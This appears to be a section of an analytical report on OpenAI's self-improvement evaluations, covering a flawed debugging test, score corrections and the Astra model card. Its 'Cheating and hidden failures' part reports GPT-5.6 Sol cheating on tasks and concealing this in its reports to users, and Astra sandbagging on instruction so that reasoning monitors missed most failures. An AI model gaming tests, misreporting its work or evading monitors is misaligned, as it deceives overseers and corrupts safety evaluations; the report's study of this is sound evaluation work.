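### What the flaw does to the old scores

A model has no chance of success on an impossible problem, but the problem still counts in the total. If u of the 20 problems are impossible, the model's success rate on the others is:

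reported score × 20/(20 − u)

The table applies this correction to three of the reported scores. These figures, and the other calculations in this section, are the author's own.

| Impossible problems | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as reported) | 2% | 5.8% | 8.33% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 11.6% | 16.7% |
| 15 | 8.0% | 23.2% | 33.3% |

The flaw alone can't explain the low scores unless it affected most of the problems, as the earlier calculation for GPT-5.2-Codex showed. It also doesn't change the models' ranking, because correcting for it multiplies every score by the same factor.

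The flaw has a larger effect on the precision of the scores. For one success in 20 problems, the 95% confidence interval is 0.1% to 25%. It widens to 0.3% to 45% if only ten of the problems were sound, and to 0.5% to 72% if only five were. The more problems were faulty, the weaker the scores are as evidence that a model is below the High threshold.

The correction also assumes that every problem was either sound or impossible. Some may have been in between, with enough evidence to narrow down the cause but not to identify it. A model could sometimes pass such a problem by guessing.

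### The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation

OpenAI already had a second debugging test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, when it dropped OPQA. This test consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to debug. OpenAI reported results from both tests in the GPT-5.5 card.

The evaluation includes six tasks related to alignment auditing, which means checking whether a model has learned to behave in ways its developers did not intend. The model being tested has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a badly designed training environment that OpenAI found in a real experiment, and the prompt doesn't tell it what to look for. This is harder than starting from a drop in a test score, because the model has to notice that something is wrong before it can explain it.

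OpenAI does not fully explain the scoring. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, which is impossible if each run made one pass-or-fail attempt at each of 41 bugs. Twenty passes would give 48.8%, 21 would give 51.2%, and a median halfway between them would be 50.0%. OpenAI must therefore have given partial credit or averaged several attempts at each bug. Astra's 78.05%, however, exactly matches 32 passes out of 41. OpenAI may have scored the two models differently, so the 28-point difference between them is only a rough measure of progress.

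In a separate analysis of GPT-5.5's results, OpenAI does explain how it treated partial help. It very roughly estimated how long each bug would have taken an experienced researcher, then compared the model's success rates on bugs of different lengths. The model passed if it gave any help that would unblock the user, including a partial explanation of the cause or the fix. Even by this generous standard, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that would have taken a researcher longer. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same rule for the headline score.

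### Why did GPT-5.5 do so much better on this test than on OPQA?

GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on the newer test and less than 5.8% on OPQA, although both involve real debugging problems from inside OpenAI. The impossible problems can't explain much of this gap. Excluding them would raise a score of 5.8% to 50.5% only if about 18 of the 20 problems were impossible. If the unconfirmed score of 1.7% is correct, GPT-5.5's success rate would be only 34% even if 19 of the 20 were impossible.

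Difficulty is a more likely explanation. Every OPQA problem held up a team for more than a day, while some of the 41 bugs took one researcher a few hours. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that took longer, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI's text doesn't give the scores by how long the bugs took, so readers can't check whether GPT-5.5 did as badly on bugs that took days as it did on OPQA.

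More lenient grading could also have contributed, if the newer test gives credit for a partial diagnosis. A model might trace a fault to the right file but misidentify the mechanism. That would help a stuck researcher, but a grader looking for the root cause might fail the answer.

The tasks may also differ in what they let the model do. OpenAI says the newer test measures whether models can "find and resolve" bugs, while OPQA required them to identify and explain a cause. A model that can change the code and run it can discover that its first theory is wrong and try another. OpenAI does not say how much of this either test allowed.

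Whatever the mix of causes, GPT-5.5's OPQA score was a poor guide to how much it could help with debugging.

### Astra's score and the missing threshold

OpenAI says Astra "improves meaningfully" over GPT-5.6 Sol on the debugging test but remains below the indicative threshold for High. The text does not give the threshold, but it must be higher than Astra's score of 78.05%. If OpenAI counts whole bugs out of 41, Astra was between one and nine bugs short.

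A model doesn't seem to need such a high score to match a mid-career research engineer. Experienced researchers eventually fixed all 41 bugs, but they were working on their own experiments and some needed days. An engineer new to those experiments might well fix fewer than 32 in the time a model gets. OpenAI uses expert scores to set its thresholds for the four biology tests linked to High, and these range from 31% to 80%. It reports no expert score for the debugging test.

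OpenAI's comments on the result don't settle the matter. OpenAI says models still solve "only a subset" of difficult debugging tasks and that research debugging is "not fully solved", but it used the same words about GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored lower. Mid-career engineers can't solve every debugging problem either, so "fully solved" is a stricter standard than the definition of High.

OpenAI concludes overall that Astra does not reach High for AI Self-Improvement. It rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also placed the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna that it released in August below High for self-improvement. It did the same for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix added to the Astra card on 22 September. These two models scored slightly lower on the debugging test than their predecessors.

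The appendix describes Astra's debugging score as below the Critical threshold, while the main text refers to the High threshold. The mismatch is probably a mistake, but readers can't check this from the score alone because neither threshold is public.

### The other four tests

The other tests in the new set cover other parts of an AI researcher's job, such as making code run faster and training models.

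| Test | What the model must do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| KernelGen 1P | Write and speed up kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, for OpenAI's own hardware | Tests of correctness and speed relative to a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a target level of accuracy as quickly as possible on one GPU | Share of the baseline training time saved |
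| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing open-source model on a given benchmark in five hours, with one GPU and internet access | Share of the gap closed between the base model and a reference version trained to follow instructions |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems, with up to three chances to see a test score | Percentile rank against a set of strong solutions |

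OpenAI says that Astra performs strongly on KernelGen 1P and beats GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT, but it gives the scores only in charts. The best human solution on NanoGPT scores 72.38%, which means it takes about 28% of the baseline time and is roughly 3.6 times as fast. A solution twice as fast as that would score about 86%, so small gains near the top of the scale can take a lot of engineering. OpenAI does not state in the text whether Astra beat the human solution. It cautions that success on a small training run doesn't show that a model could design and operate one at the scale of OpenAI's largest models.

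The PostTrainBench Lite results show most clearly what the models get wrong. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were better than GPT-5.5 at choosing training data and running experiments in the time available. But they often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and could not reliably design a full training recipe for different models and goals. When they reasoned for longer, they sometimes made what OpenAI calls "a poor research decision" by focusing too narrowly on the benchmark score, which made the results worse.

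OpenAI combines its results into an index of recursive self-improvement, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The gain is evidence of broad progress between two models released only months apart. But a combined score can hide weaknesses in individual skills, so it is weak evidence of whether Sol could do an engineer's whole job.

The new tests fix one weakness in the OPQA results. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has plotted scores at several levels of reasoning effort, which helps readers see whether a model would do better if it reasoned longer. However, four of the five tests give the model a number to improve. Only the debugging test focuses on working out why something went wrong, which was the point of OPQA.

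### Cheating and hidden failures

A model asked to improve a score can cheat instead of doing the work. On KernelGen 1P, for example, it could tamper with the speed measurement, which OpenAI treats as an invalid shortcut. On PostTrainBench Lite, another model looks for attempts that cheat and scores them zero.

According to OpenAI, METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider its estimate of the model's time horizon robust. The UK AI Security Institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. Sol often described its strategies as cheating in its private reasoning, then downplayed or omitted them in its reports to the user. If OpenAI's checks miss some cheating of this kind, its scores will overstate what the models can do.

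METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test results and on incident reports from OpenAI. Like METR's assessment of GPT-5, this judgment is evidence that Sol is below Critical, but doesn't show whether it is below High.

Sandbagging would instead lower the scores. When OpenAI told Astra to fail deliberately on Monorepo-Bench and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught none of the failures. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a similar monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

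The results mean that OpenAI can't rely on reading Astra's reasoning to rule out sandbagging when it gets a low score. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the results don't suggest that it sandbagged on the self-improvement tests.

### How do the models do in actual research?

Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This claim sounds more ambitious than OpenAI's test results. OpenAI defines such an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days.

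That is close to the definition of High, which involves giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Both positions can be right if the intern needs much more supervision than an engineer would, and there is some evidence that it does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

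The figure also suggests one reason a model can be more useful than its OPQA score indicates. In ordinary work, a person can correct the model halfway through a task, but in OPQA nobody could tell it that it was pursuing the wrong theory.

Outside researchers have given agents more open-ended work. In two case studies for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

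Two case studies can't show how often agents fail at research, and neither involved Astra. But they suggest that an agent can be good at engineering and have poor research judgement. All five of OpenAI's replacement tests give the model a goal and require it to do the technical work, so a model could do well on them and still be poor at deciding which results are worth having. That weakness would keep it below the Critical threshold but would matter much less for High, because an assistant can leave those decisions to the researcher.
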